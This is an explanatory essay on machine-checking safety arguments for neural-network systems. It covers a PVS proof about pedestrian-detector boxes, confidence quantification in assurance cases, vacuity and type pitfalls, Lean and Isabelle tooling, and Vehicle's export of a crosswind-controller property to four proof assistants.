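In the PVS file, `dnn` is a function from images to bounding boxes. The file includes no weights, layers or accuracy figures. `IMG` and `BB` are also declared only by name, so PVS has no information about pixels or coordinates. The rest of the file gives equally little detail.

| Item | What the file declares |
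|---|---|
| The network | A function from images to boxes |
| The post-processor | A function from boxes to boxes |
| The label and the ground truth | Two functions from images to boxes |
| Covering | A relation between two boxes |
| The training data and the ODD | Two properties of images |

None of these items has a definition. The proof otherwise uses only the four axioms, E1 to E4. The network is an opaque function that appears only in E1 and E2, so the theorem holds for any function that satisfies those two axioms, whether it is a network with millions of weights or a program that returns the same box for every image.

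The enlargement factors, 1.9 and 1.2, do not appear in the file either. They affect only whether E2 is true, so the proof would use the same commands if the post-processor enlarged boxes by 5% or not at all.

Because of this generality, a company that retrains its detector and measures new factors can keep the proof unchanged, though it has to check E2 again. E2 is partly true by construction, because the engineers chose the factors to make the boxes large enough on the training images. But if the detector missed a labelled pedestrian in a training image, E2 is false for that image whatever the factors are.

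### Full confidence in a goal that does not follow

Engineers can rarely be certain of a premise such as E1, so several methods attach numbers to the claims in an assurance case and calculate a confidence for the goal. Many of them use Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) illustrates this with an indicator light. An observer might assign 0.2 of their belief to the light being on and 0.5 to its being off, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. An ordinary probability would have to divide that 0.3 between "on" and "off".

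Cheng and colleagues used their example to criticise these calculations. If the assessors have full confidence in both E1 and E2, they may combine the two figures and conclude that G1 also deserves full confidence, even though G1 does not follow without E3. Because E3 is missing from the diagram, nobody assigns it a number, and the calculation leaves out any doubt about the labels.

The danger is real, but the methods are less naive than this account suggests. One of those that Cheng and colleagues cite comes from Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*. For an argument whose premises are jointly sufficient, they calculate belief in the conclusion c as

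Bel(c) = Bel(w) × Bel(a₁) × … × Bel(aₙ),

where a₁ to aₙ are the premises and w is the warrant, the justification for inferring the conclusion from them. Full confidence in E1 and E2 yields full confidence in G1 only if the assessors also have full confidence in the inference. Anyone who had noticed the problem with the labels would give the warrant a lower score.

In Cyra and Górski's example of such a gap, an argument that a health-monitoring system receives valid information covers only the main channels for that information. An inventory also lists some less important channels, so the assessor rates the warrant "tolerable" instead of "acceptable". Guiochet and colleagues similarly multiply confidence in the evidence by confidence in the inference.

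Newer methods make the inference more prominent. In *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024) write the relation between premises and conclusion as logical expressions and quantify the uncertainty of each one. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) attach an explicit warrant to every step. In their worked example, the assessors have full confidence in every piece of evidence and a belief of 0.95 in each inference, so the inferences alone reduce belief in the top goal to 0.86.

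None of these methods finds the gap, though. An assessor has to score the warrant, and one who reads "label" and "pedestrian" as the same thing will see no reason to lower the score. Even a low score would not identify what is missing. The failed PVS proof did identify it, because Cheng and colleagues had to find a specific statement that would let the proof go through. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, make the more general point that nobody can be certain a conclusion follows from its premises unless someone formalises the claims and proves the implication. The PVS proof settles whether G1 follows from E1 to E4, but leaves doubt about the premises and the translation.

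### Is the figure an upper bound?

Cheng and colleagues concluded that a confidence figure calculated from such a diagram is only an upper bound. This is correct in one sense, because the figure for an incomplete argument is an upper bound on the figure for the completed one. Each added premise multiplies the figure by a number between 0 and 1, which cannot raise it. Suppose the assessors' confidence is 0.9 in E1 and 1 in E2, and they overlook the gap and give the inference a confidence of 1. The product for G1 is 0.9. If they then add E3 with a confidence of 0.8, and the premises are independent, the figure drops to 0.72.

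The probability that G1 is true can exceed the supposed upper bound of 0.9, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad. Suppose some labels cut off three pixels of a foot, which makes E3 false, but the enlarged boxes extend 20 pixels beyond the labels and so still cover the pedestrians. G1 could then have a probability of 0.95.

For a complete argument, the calculation gives a lower bound on the conclusion's probability. The conclusion is true whenever all the premises are, so it is at least as probable as the premises taken together. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives two versions of the bound. If the premises are independent, the bound is the product of their probabilities, here 0.72. If they may be related in unknown ways, the bound is 1 minus the sum of the doubts. The doubts about E1 and E3 are 0.1 and 0.2,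 so G1 has a probability of at least 0.7. Nešić and colleagues also calculate a lower bound, partly because nobody can reliably estimate how probable a conclusion is when some of its premises are false. Cyra and Górski's rule is consistent with this reading too, because it always sets the conclusion's plausibility, their term for the most belief that new evidence could justify, to 1.

The original argument from E1 and E2 alone has no such guarantee. G1 may be more probable than the calculated 0.9, or much less probable if the labels are poor. A figure of 100% is an upper bound only because no probability exceeds 100%. Cheng and colleagues' example therefore supports a stronger criticism than the one they made. If the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, the calculated number is neither an upper nor a lower bound on its probability.

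Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assessors should establish that an argument is logically sound before assigning numbers to it. (Rushby was one of the original developers of PVS.) They object to using a single Dempster–Shafer calculation to judge soundness, weigh counterevidence and measure strength. They also no longer recommend either of the simple lower bounds for general use, because the bounds shrink with every level of a large argument until the top claim always looks doubtful.

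Part of their case rests on a NASA review, Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), which examined twelve methods and found examples with implausible results for nine of them. In one example, an argument concludes that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated each listed hazard. This depends on the list being complete, a premise with much the same role as E3. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the method's confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute most of the implausible results to methods that score arguments without first checking their logic. An argument with a premise held at 0.01% confidence would fail that check and so would not be scored.

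### A small exercise

The PVS development has four axioms and two proofs, which use eleven commands in total. Cheng and colleagues presented the work at a 2022 workshop on AI safety engineering. It covers one type of detector and one type of failure, a box that is too small. They simplified the setting to make the proof manageable. They report no experiments with a trained detector or a deployed system. The factors 1.9 and 1.2 come from the three boxes in the worked example.

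E3 is the useful discovery. Annotation errors are a familiar problem, but the diagram did not mention them, even though specialists wrote the argument and intended to formalise it. A careful reviewer might have found the same gap on paper. The study did not compare PVS with ordinary review, so it offers no evidence about how often formalisation finds problems that reviewers miss.

Cheng and colleagues consider the effort of translation mild. They expect it to be spread over many rounds of development, because each round changes only part of the argument, but they do not report how long the translation took. They plan to cover other kinds of detector failure and to have software work out the weakest premise that would complete a failed proof. They also want to replace E1, the premise that extends the argument from the training images to the road, with weaker claims that engineers can measure.

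## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

PVS confirmed that G1, the claim that the enlarged boxes cover pedestrians throughout the operational design domain (ODD), follows from axioms E1 to E4. It could not confirm that these formulas express what Cheng and colleagues meant, because a proof assistant only relates formulas to other formulas, so a formula with the wrong meaning can still have a correct proof.

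*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) uses a pattern that divides the claim "the system meets this requirement" into three parts: the formal model matches the system, the formula expresses the requirement, and the model satisfies the formula. A proof assistant can settle only the third, so people usually have to review the other two. The formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, also leaves it to reviewers to decide whether requirements are correct.

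Besides rereading the formulas, reviewers can test a formalisation for four faults. Its axioms may contradict each other, they may be false of the world, a statement may be true only vacuously, or a type may have no way to represent a failure. The PVS theory is small enough for all four tests.

### Axioms that contradict each other

Any statement follows from a contradiction, so if the axioms are inconsistent, a proof assistant will accept a proof of G1 and also a proof that G1 is false. Suppose someone takes the Lean axiom `finds`, which states that the detector finds the pedestrian in every image from the ODD, and adds two more axioms stating that a certain foggy image `d0` is in the ODD and that the detector misses the pedestrian in it. Lean can then prove both `Found d0` and its negation. It raises no error, because it accepts axioms without proof.

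A model gives every undefined symbol a meaning that makes all the axioms true. Building one shows that no contradiction follows from the axioms. Searching for a contradiction and failing to find one is weaker evidence, because the search may have stopped too soon.

The PVS axioms are satisfiable. One model has a single image, which is both the whole training set and the whole ODD. Boxes are ordinary rectangles, and Cover means geometric containment. The pedestrian occupies pixel columns 100 to 140, the label runs from 95 to 145, and the detector's box runs from 105 to 135. Enlarged by the factor of 1.9, the detector's box runs from 91.5 to 148.5. If the heights are nested in the same way, the enlarged box covers the label (E2) and the label covers the pedestrian (E3). Containment is transitive (E4), and E1 holds because the ODD contains nothing outside the training data.

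### Axioms that are false of the world

Consistent axioms can still describe a system incorrectly. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. *The HACMS program*, an account of a research programme that used formal methods to eliminate exploitable bugs, cites an analysis of CompCert to show that flaws in a model of the real system can invalidate such a proof.

A person, unlike a proof assistant, can check an axiom against real roads, but E1 is hard to judge directly because it covers every possible relation between boxes. The remedy is to derive consequences from E1 until one is simple enough to recognise as true or false.

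E1 requires that any relation that holds on every training image also hold on every image in the ODD. This implies that every image in the ODD is a training image, which is a much stronger claim than that the training data resemble the road. Cheng and colleagues do not mention this consequence. E1 holds for every choice of Behavior, F₁ and F₂, so we can choose them to prove it.

1. Take two different boxes, b₁ and b₂. Let F₂(d) be b₁ if d is a training image and b₂ if it is not. This is allowed because F₂ can be any function from images to boxes.
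2. Let Behavior(A, B) mean that B equals b₁. A plays no part in it, so the detector's output makes no difference and F₁ can be anything.
3. On every training image, F₂(d) is b₁, so Behavior holds. The condition in E1 is therefore met.
4. By E1, Behavior also holds on every image in the ODD, so F₂(d) is b₁ there too.
5. F₂ gives b₁ only for training images. Every image in the ODD is therefore a training image.

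The converse is immediate. If the training data include the whole ODD, anything true of all the training images is true throughout the ODD. E1 is thus equivalent to

∀d: ODD(d) → Training(d).

The derivation works only if at least two different boxes exist. The PVS file does not guarantee this, because it leaves the type `BB` undefined, but any camera image has room for far more than two.

Cheng and colleagues describe E1 as a condition on the network's behaviour, but the equivalent formula does not mention the network, so its truth would not change if the detector drew its boxes at random. The formula is false for a real car, because sensor noise alone makes an exact repeat of a training image practically impossible. If E1 were true, the proof would extend the result to the road only because every image encountered there would already be in the training data.

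The researchers did not present E1 as realistic, and they plan to relax it. The proof uses only one instance of E1, the one for Cover, Enlarge and ground_truth, so a premise limited to that case would have been enough.

### Vacuous truth

A statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, and "every X has this property" is true when there are no Xs. Logicians call such statements vacuously true. For example, if a data set has no snow pictures, it is vacuously true that a detector finds every pedestrian in the data set's snow pictures.

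Foster and colleagues found this fault in Tokeneer, a system that uses identity cards and fingerprints to control the door to a secure enclave. One of its security requirements is that the door may unlock only when the time is close to the permitted entry period. The developers' formula applied this requirement to an operation during which the system's internal clock never advances, so a condition on the time could hold trivially. Foster and colleagues left the requirement unproved. A meaningful version would have to include the operation that reads the clock and need a longer proof.

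One test for vacuity is to prove that the condition can be met, for example that the ODD contains at least one image with a pedestrian. Another is to try to prove the opposite conclusion from the same condition. Proofs of both "if P, then Q" and "if P, then not Q" would show that P is never true.

The PVS axioms allow vacuous readings. In one model, the ODD is empty, so G1 is true of any detector. In another, Cover holds between any two boxes, so the position of the pedestrian makes no difference. The axioms also have a sensible reading, because the one-image model contains a pedestrian and Cover means containment in it. Defining Cover by the edges of the boxes and adding an axiom that the ODD is not empty would rule out both vacuous models.

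The difficulty is worse for a real car, because the theorem has the form "if E1 to E4, then G1" and E1 is false of the car. The theorem is therefore vacuously true of the car and gives no information about whether G1 holds.

### Types with no room for a failure

Unlike a bad axiom, which someone can read and reject, a badly chosen type can exclude a failure without an explicit statement. Reviewers can check for this by trying to write an example of each failure from the hazard analysis in the formal language.

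The most important failure of a pedestrian detector is to miss a pedestrian. In the PVS file, the detector has the type `[IMG -> BB]`, a function from images to boxes, so it must return exactly one box for every image. It cannot return no box, or two boxes for two pedestrians. The label and the ground truth have the same type, so in this formalization every image, even one of an empty road, contains exactly one pedestrian.

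The formulas in the paper's text do not have this limit. There, DNN(d) stands for the predicted boxes, in the plural, and Cover compares one group of boxes with another. The restriction appeared when Cheng and colleagues wrote the PVS file. A definition closer to the text, in Lean, is

```
def Covers (found real : List Box) : Prop :=
  ∀ p ∈ real, ∃ b ∈ found, Contains b p
```

The condition requires every box `p` around a real pedestrian to be contained in some box `b` from the detector. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∈ means "in". If the detector returns an empty list when a pedestrian is present, the condition is false, as it should be. If there are no pedestrians, it is vacuously true, which is also right. The condition still allows false alarms, and ruling them out would need a separate condition.

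The file leaves `BB` undefined, so a reader could take it to mean a list of boxes instead of a single box, and the same eleven commands would still prove G1. Only the comment "Bounding box" beside the declaration favours the single-box reading, and PVS ignores it. Reading `BB` as a list would not help with E1, since there are also at least two different lists of boxes.

Arithmetic can hide failures in the same way. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. In Lean, dividing a real number by zero gives zero, so that division is defined for any two real numbers. A pedestrian 50 metres from a stationary car would then have a time to collision of 0 seconds, which is below the four-second threshold of the SMIRK braking system. PVS instead requires a proof that the divisor is not zero.

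Types can also expose mistakes. *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) adds the metric system of units to Isabelle so that it can check the physical quantities in a safety controller for an underwater vehicle. A formula that adds a speed to a distance then produces an error. But the requirements use "velocity" for the vehicle's overall velocity in some places and refer to horizontal or vertical velocity in others. All three are measured in metres per second, so checking units won't catch a formula that uses the wrong one. For example, the controller may enter its main operating mode only when the overall velocity is below 0.1 m/s. A vehicle sinking straight down at 0.2 m/s fails that condition, but would meet it if the formula used horizontal velocity instead.

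### Checking the steps of an argument in Lean

In the PVS study, three specialists translated one small argument by hand. Researchers at the University of Toronto have tried to make the same kind of check available to engineers who do not write proofs. Engineers could still make mistakes when filling in the researchers' earlier templates for valid reasoning steps, and someone had to review the result by hand. The tool that Viger, Murphy and colleagues describe in *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments* converts informal claims into Lean properties, breaks them into smaller properties and generates proofs that the smaller properties together imply the original ones.

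Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, set out the logic. A claim consists of a set X and a property P, and it means

∀x ∈ X: P(x).

A strategy replaces a claim C with smaller claims C₁ to Cₙ. It is deductive if

(C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) ⇒ C.

Some strategies split the property, so that "the detector finds the pedestrian and reports the right distance" becomes two claims about the same images. Others split the set X, and Lean then also requires a proof that the parts cover all of X. For example, an argument that treats day and night separately fails if the ODD includes dusk and neither part does.

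The step from the training images to the road would also fail. It replaces a claim about every image in the ODD with the same claim about every training image, so it is complete only if the training images include the whole ODD. E1 means exactly this, but it takes a derivation to see it. In the Toronto method, the condition would be explicit, and the engineer would still have to prove it.

The tool offers about 30 ready-made patterns for statements about the order of events, such as "P always happens before Q", so that users don't have to write Lean. The user draws the system as a diagram of states and transitions and chooses patterns for the claims. The tool then searches a collection of proved lemmas and returns a complete or partial proof. One lemma states that if P always precedes Q and Q always precedes R, then P always precedes R.

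Another lemma derives "P always precedes Q" from "Q never happens". In the worked example, the claim is that a vending machine's customer always pays before the machine restarts. A machine that never restarts satisfies this claim vacuously, and Lean would accept the step because it is valid. A person must still judge whether that is what the engineer wanted, whether the diagram matches the machine, whether the chosen pattern expresses the sentence, and whether the evidence supports the smallest claims.

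Murphy and colleagues consider formalising whole assurance cases neither realistic nor desirable. People with very different backgrounds have to read these documents, and much of the evidence in them shows only that errors are unlikely enough.

### Keeping sentences and proofs together in Isabelle

Isabelle/SACM keeps the entire assurance case, including its natural-language text, inside the proof assistant. SACM, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, is an industry standard that unifies Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and similar notations. Authors write claims as text with links to requirements, definitions and theorems. Isabelle checks that every linked item exists and is of the right kind, and that every linked theorem has a proof. When someone edits part of the model, Isabelle rechecks whatever depends on it. This should prevent formal models from diverging from the requirements they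 came from.

Foster and colleagues tried the method on Tokeneer, which had already passed an independent security evaluation at a high level. Their Isabelle model has 60 state variables and 38 main operations. They proved three security requirements for which the original developers had given only semi-formal arguments. The proofs required them to strengthen some of the specification's invariants (conditions that hold in every state) and add others. One new invariant guarantees that the system has accepted a fingerprint or an authorisation certificate by the time it is ready to unlock the door. The original developers knew that invariants were missing, but had left them out because adding them would take a long time and, in their opinion, contribute little.

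The formula for the door-unlocking requirement is named FSFR1. The Isabelle document includes the claim that FSFR1 is a valid formalisation of the requirement, marked with the keyword `assumed`. Isabelle doesn't check this claim, but readers can see that a person has to.

The links do not guarantee that the reasoning is right either. In the diagram of the argument, Tokeneer meets the unlocking requirement because FSFR1 has a proof. Foster and colleagues translated this diagram into Isabelle by hand, and the published text reverses the inference. The premise is that Tokeneer meets the requirement, and the conclusion is that FSFR1 can be verified. Isabelle reported no error because both claims exist and have the right type. An inference in Isabelle/SACM records that the author asserts a step. In the Toronto method and the PVS study, the software has to derive the conclusion, so it would accept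 the reverse of a valid step only if that also had a proof.

### Is it worth the cost?

All of this takes skilled labour, and it is not obvious that the benefits justify it. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) reviewed twenty papers that proposed formalising safety or similar arguments. None offered substantial evidence of a benefit, or even of a problem that formalisation could solve.

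Graydon distinguishes formal fallacies from informal ones. A formal fallacy is a flaw in an argument's structure. It remains visible when meaningless symbols replace all the terms, so software can find it. An informal fallacy depends on what the terms mean. Graydon's example has three premises: banks are next to rivers, the Desert Bank is a bank, and each bank is next to whatever banks are next to. From these, the logic programming language Prolog derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river.

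Which kind occurs in practice? Graydon uses a review by William Greenwell and colleagues, who examined three real safety arguments and found 45 fallacies.

| Fallacy | Instances |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 |
| Ambiguous language | 10 |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 |
| Red herring | 5 |
| Generalising too hastily | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 |
| Assuming that a whole has the properties of its parts | 2 |

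None of these is strictly formal. A proof checker can stop an author from drawing the wrong conclusion from formal premises, but the author can still assert a premise that the evidence doesn't support. Graydon also points out that two of the twenty papers formalise GSN itself incorrectly, because their rules forbid one goal from directly supporting another, which the notation allows.

The PVS study supports Graydon's analysis in that E1 is a hasty generalisation, which Graydon had warned an author might write into the logic as a rule. But the study also weakens Graydon's conclusion, because Cheng and colleagues exposed an informal fallacy when they had to choose symbols for the formulas. The fallacy was ambiguous language that confused labels with pedestrians.

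Formalising an assurance case takes time and can also make it harder to understand, because many of the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who need to read it have no training in formal logic. If their misunderstandings lead to more mistakes than the proof checker prevents, formalisation makes the system less safe.

Rushby (2010) proposed checking safety-case arguments by machine. As Graydon reports, Rushby argued that this would free human experts for questions that need their judgement, and recalled that theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own verification work. In a later paper he suggested that assessors could explore an argument by removing an assumption and seeing how the proof fails. But he wrote that the value of this depends on whether unsound arguments are a significant hazard in real safety cases, and called for experiments to find out. Graydon credits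 him as the only proponent in the survey to acknowledge that the benefit is still a hypothesis.

Later defenders have narrowed their claims more than they have answered the objection. Murphy and colleagues formalise only the deductive parts of an argument and hide the Lean code from the user, which should reduce the cost. However, as evidence that real assurance cases contain fallacies, they cite the same review in which Graydon found no strictly formal ones. Foster and colleagues agree that an assurance case can never be fully formal and conclude that tools should hold both formal and informal content. Better automation also let them prove requirements that the Tokeneer developers had considered too expensive to prove.

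Engineers built a machine-checked safety case for a radiotherapy machine in about 2,700 lines of code, and the checks uncovered safety-critical flaws in a pre-release version of the control software. This is some evidence that such checks are useful in practice, but the flaws were in a program, and a learned detector has no program text in which to look for similar ones.

Graydon proposed experiments that could settle much of the dispute. In one, two groups of volunteers would review the same argument, one group looking only for informal fallacies and the other for both formal and informal ones. The experimenters would compare how long the groups took and count the formal fallacies that people missed. Other experiments would measure how long formalisation takes and how well readers without training in logic understand the result. Neither the PVS study nor the Tokeneer study had a comparison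 group.

### When software writes the formulas

Language models could reduce the work of translation. *Trusta* (2023) combines them with formal methods to reason about assurance cases. It is hard to measure how often such a translator makes mistakes, because the easy measures would miss a mistake like E1. These count the formulas that a proof assistant can parse, or those that lead to a finished proof, and E1 would pass both tests. Only a person who compares the formula with the sentence can decide whether it is faithful, and for E1 that means working out what the formula implies.

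The mistakes that survive also tend to favour the conclusion that the system is safe. When a translator makes a premise too weak or the goal too strong, the proof fails and someone looks for the reason, as happened with the missing premise about labels. If a premise is too strong or the goal too weak, the proof succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

A program that revises its formulas until a proof goes through would worsen this bias. It could make the proof easier by merging the label and the ground truth into one symbol, adding an axiom as strong as E1, or choosing a type in which no detector can miss anyone. One precaution is to have people approve the statement before the program starts on the proof, and to prevent the program from changing it afterward.

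Proofs have become much easier to produce. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs that are too long for anyone to read. People can trust the result without reading the proof, but they still have to read the statement. In mathematics, the statement is usually short and rests on definitions already used in many other theorems. If one of those definitions were wrong, some familiar result would probably have failed. The definitions in an argument about a pedestrian detector have not been tested in this way. Terms like Training, ODD and ground_truth may appear in only one file, and they refer to stored photographs, roads and people.

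Making proofs easier removes some reasons for writing a poor statement. Cheng and colleagues simplified some of their assumptions to complete the formal proof, and the Tokeneer developers left out invariants to save time. If software can redo a proof in minutes, engineers can replace one box with a list of boxes, or define Cover properly, with almost no extra work.

Testing for a faulty statement also comes to take less effort. Engineers can have software search for a model of the axioms, try to prove the negation of each conclusion, and derive hundreds of consequences from each premise. They can also have a sentence translated twice, independently, and ask for a proof that the translations are equivalent. A counterexample would show that one translation is wrong or that the sentence is ambiguous. A proof of equivalence would be weaker evidence, since both translators may have made the same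 mistake, such as reading "label" as "pedestrian".

A person still has to recognise an unwanted consequence when the software produces one. The formula ∀d: ODD(d) → Training(d) means that everything a car may see on the road is in a fixed set of stored images, but it looks harmless to a reader who does not know what ODD and Training stand for.

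## The network as an unknown function in a proof about the whole system

The theorem that Cheng and colleagues proved in PVS is about boxes in an image, so it cannot establish that a car will stop in time. A proof about a car also needs a model of how the car moves and how its software uses the network's output. In such proofs, Daggitt and colleagues treat the network as an opaque function, much as in the PVS file, and give the proof assistant one fact about that function.

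### Splitting the proof

They write the system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software that calls it, and W is a model of the physical world. The goal is Φ(W(S(N))), for example that the car stays on the road. To reach it, they choose a network property ψ and prove

ψ(N) ∧ ∀f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

The first half of the proof shows that the actual network N has property ψ. The second shows that the whole system meets its specification when any function f with property ψ takes the network's place. Taking f to be N proves that the system meets its specification with the actual network.

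The network's weights matter only for proving ψ(N), which a neural solver handles. The general proof holds for every function f, so none of its steps can depend on particular weights. As with the PVS proof, retraining the network leaves the general proof valid, and only the solver has to run again.

The hard part is choosing ψ. The general statement is false if ψ is too weak. If ψ is too strong, the network won't satisfy it, and if no function can satisfy it, the general statement is vacuously true. In practice, people work backwards by trying to prove Φ and seeing which assumptions about the network the proof requires.

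Fully automatic tools avoid this search. They analyse the network together with its surroundings and compute, step by step, every state the system could reach. But their guarantees cover a limited number of steps, rarely more than a few hundred according to Daggitt and colleagues, and the computation slows sharply as the system becomes more complex. In a proof assistant, a person can use induction to cover a trip of any length.

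Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, a talk about this work, explains why replacing the unknown function with a definition of the network inside the proof assistant fails. Even small networks have tens of millions of parameters, and just writing one down may crash the prover. PyTorch, the library in which many developers train networks, has more than 3,500 types of operation, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks in provers supported only three.

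### A car in a crosswind

The standard example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore verified a version with a conventional controller in 1990. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) replaces the controller with a neural network.

The road is 6 units wide, so the car is on it while its position is between −3 and 3. Position, sideways velocity, wind speed and sensor reading all start at 0. The following happens at every time step:

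1. The wind speed changes by at most 1.
2. The car's sideways velocity and the new wind speed are added to its position.
3. A sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25.
4. The controller receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in sideways velocity.

The system property Φ is that the car is on the road after any sequence of permitted wind changes and sensor errors, however long. The network property ψ is

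|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

The expression 2x − y is a forecast of the car's next position, since a car that has just moved from y to x will reach x + (x − y) if it repeats that movement. A perfect controller would return y − 2x, which would bring the car back to the centre. ψ requires the controller's output to differ from that value by less than 1.25.

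In the proof of Φ, the previous position is p₀, the current one is p₁ and the next one is p₂. The sensor errors are e₀ and e₁, so y = p₀ + e₀ and x = p₁ + e₁.

1. In the next step, the car repeats its last movement, p₁ − p₀, except for the controller's correction and the new change in the wind, w. Therefore p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + controller(x, y) + w.
2. Replacing the positions by the readings minus their errors gives p₂ = [controller(x, y) + 2x − y] − 2e₁ + e₀ + w.
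3. The part in brackets is below 1.25 in size by ψ. The other three terms are at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1. The size of p₂ is therefore below 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.

The last step can use ψ because |p₀| and |p₁| are at most 3, which keeps both readings between −3.25 and 3.25. Therefore, if two successive positions are on the road, the next one is too. The car starts at 0 and the first change in the wind moves it by at most 1, so by induction it never leaves the road.

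The argument puts no limit on the wind speed or on the car's sideways velocity, only on their combined effect. The wind can strengthen indefinitely as long as the car fully counteracts it, which no real car could do. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues accept this as a simplification. Their network has more than 20,000 nodes, compared with 10 or 20 in earlier Coq proofs, but they admit that the task requires far fewer. The formula y − 2x would be enough, and the general proof would be the same length for the formula as for the network.

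#### A slightly worse sensor

If the sensor error can reach 0.3, the sum becomes 1.25 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 1 = 3.15, and the induction fails. Readings can also reach 3.3, where ψ does not constrain the controller.

The proof fails, and the theorem is in fact false. The controller y − 2x + 1.2 is a counterexample. It satisfies ψ because its output always differs from the perfect value by exactly 1.2, but it can drive the car off the road in three steps.

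| Step | Wind speed | Position | Sensor error | Reading | New sideways velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.1 | | | |

The actual network may still be safe with this sensor, because it may stay closer to the perfect value than ψ requires. Engineers could use the solver to check a bound of 1.1 for readings up to 3.3, which would again make the sum 3. For a sensor error of up to ε, the controller's bound can be at most 2 − 3ε. Every extra 0.1 of sensor error lowers that limit by 0.3, and the limit reaches zero at an error of two-thirds.

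### The same assumption in four provers

Daggitt and colleagues write ψ in Vehicle, a small language and tool for properties of networks. Vehicle can use the property to train a network, translate it into questions for the solver Marabou, and export it to a proof assistant. The exported files for the crosswind controller contain lines like these, shortened here:

```
Agda
  postulate controller : InputVector → OutputVector
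  safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x

Rocq
  Parameter controller : InputVector -> OutputVector.
  Axiom safe : forall x, safeInput x -> safeOutput x.

Isabelle/HOL
  locale WindController =
    fixes controller :: "InputVector ⇒ OutputVector"
    assumes safe: "∀x. safeInput x ⟶ safeOutput controller x"

Imandra
  let controller : input_vector -> output_vector = () [@@opaque]
  axiom safe x = safe_input x ==> safe_output x
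```

In each prover, one line introduces the controller without defining it and another states ψ. Agda's `postulate` and Rocq's `Parameter` declare that a function of the given type exists. Imandra's definitions must be executable, so Vehicle supplies an empty body and marks the function `opaque`, which prevents the prover from unfolding the definition.

The languages differ in how they record that the controller takes exactly two readings. In Agda and Rocq, the type of the input can include the number 2. Isabelle's types can't depend on numbers, so Vehicle defines a new type that contains only lists of the right shape. It also generates a proof that this type is not empty, which Isabelle requires. Agda's library has no standard real numbers, so Vehicle uses fractions there. This is sound as long as the network does not compute functions such as tanh, whose values are generally not fractions.

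#### Local and global assumptions

A global axiom holds in the rest of its file and in every file that imports that file. Suppose a typo changed the bound in ψ from 1.25 to −1.25. No absolute value is below a negative number, so no controller could have the property and the axiom would be contradictory. The prover would then accept a proof of any statement in these files, including 0 = 1 or the safety of an unrelated car.

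Isabelle's locales prevent such a contradiction from spreading. A locale is a named context with its own fixed symbols and assumptions, which theorems proved inside it can use. Outside the locale, Isabelle attaches the assumptions to each theorem, so the crosswind result becomes "for every controller f, if f has property ψ, the car stays on the road". With the typing error, this theorem would be vacuously true and useless, but 0 = 1 would still have no proof outside the locale.

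A user can also apply a locale's theorems to a particular function by proving that the function meets the assumptions. For the controller y − 2x, the proof is one line of algebra, because the expression in ψ is then always 0. This proof also shows that ψ is satisfiable. Users of the other provers can get much the same protection by making ψ a premise of their theorem instead of an axiom.

#### Keeping the proof and the network in step

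Neither form of assumption detects a replaced network. Vehicle therefore stores the solver's result with a hash of the network file, a short value that changes if the file does. According to Vehicle's documentation page *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, Agda and Rocq can call Vehicle to compare the hashes when they check a proof. Rocq then treats ψ as a lemma, not an axiom. The comparison is fast because the solver does not run again.

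This protection has gaps. Agda saves its own results, so it may not detect a changed network until the next session. The Isabelle and Imandra versions do not use the stored results, so users have to check that the assumption still describes the current network.

In all four provers, the conclusion depends on the solver being right about ψ(N) and on Vehicle translating ψ correctly. The crosswind network, for instance, receives the sensor reading x rescaled to (x + 4)/8. If an exported file lacked the brackets, the expression would become x + 4/8, and the assumption would be about inputs that the solver never checked. Daggitt and colleagues consider such a mismatch unlikely because Vehicle's language is small.

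#### The effort

Connecting a prover to Vehicle requires some code in the prover and some in Vehicle, which is written in Haskell. Much of the prover code defines tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks take as input and return.

| Prover | Lines for tensors | Other lines in the prover | Lines of Haskell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | 192 | 204 | 772 |
| Rocq | 939 | 219 | 720 |
| Isabelle/HOL | 783 (already available) | 178 | 981 |
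| Imandra | 1,055 | 684 | 862 |

Daggitt and colleagues report an average of 775 lines of prover code, although the figures in their table average closer to 870, even excluding Isabelle's existing library. Both numbers are small compared with the 64,000 lines that connect Vehicle to training software and solvers, and every prover can share that code. The counts come from Vehicle's designers and exclude the proof about the car itself.

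### Systems that change continuously

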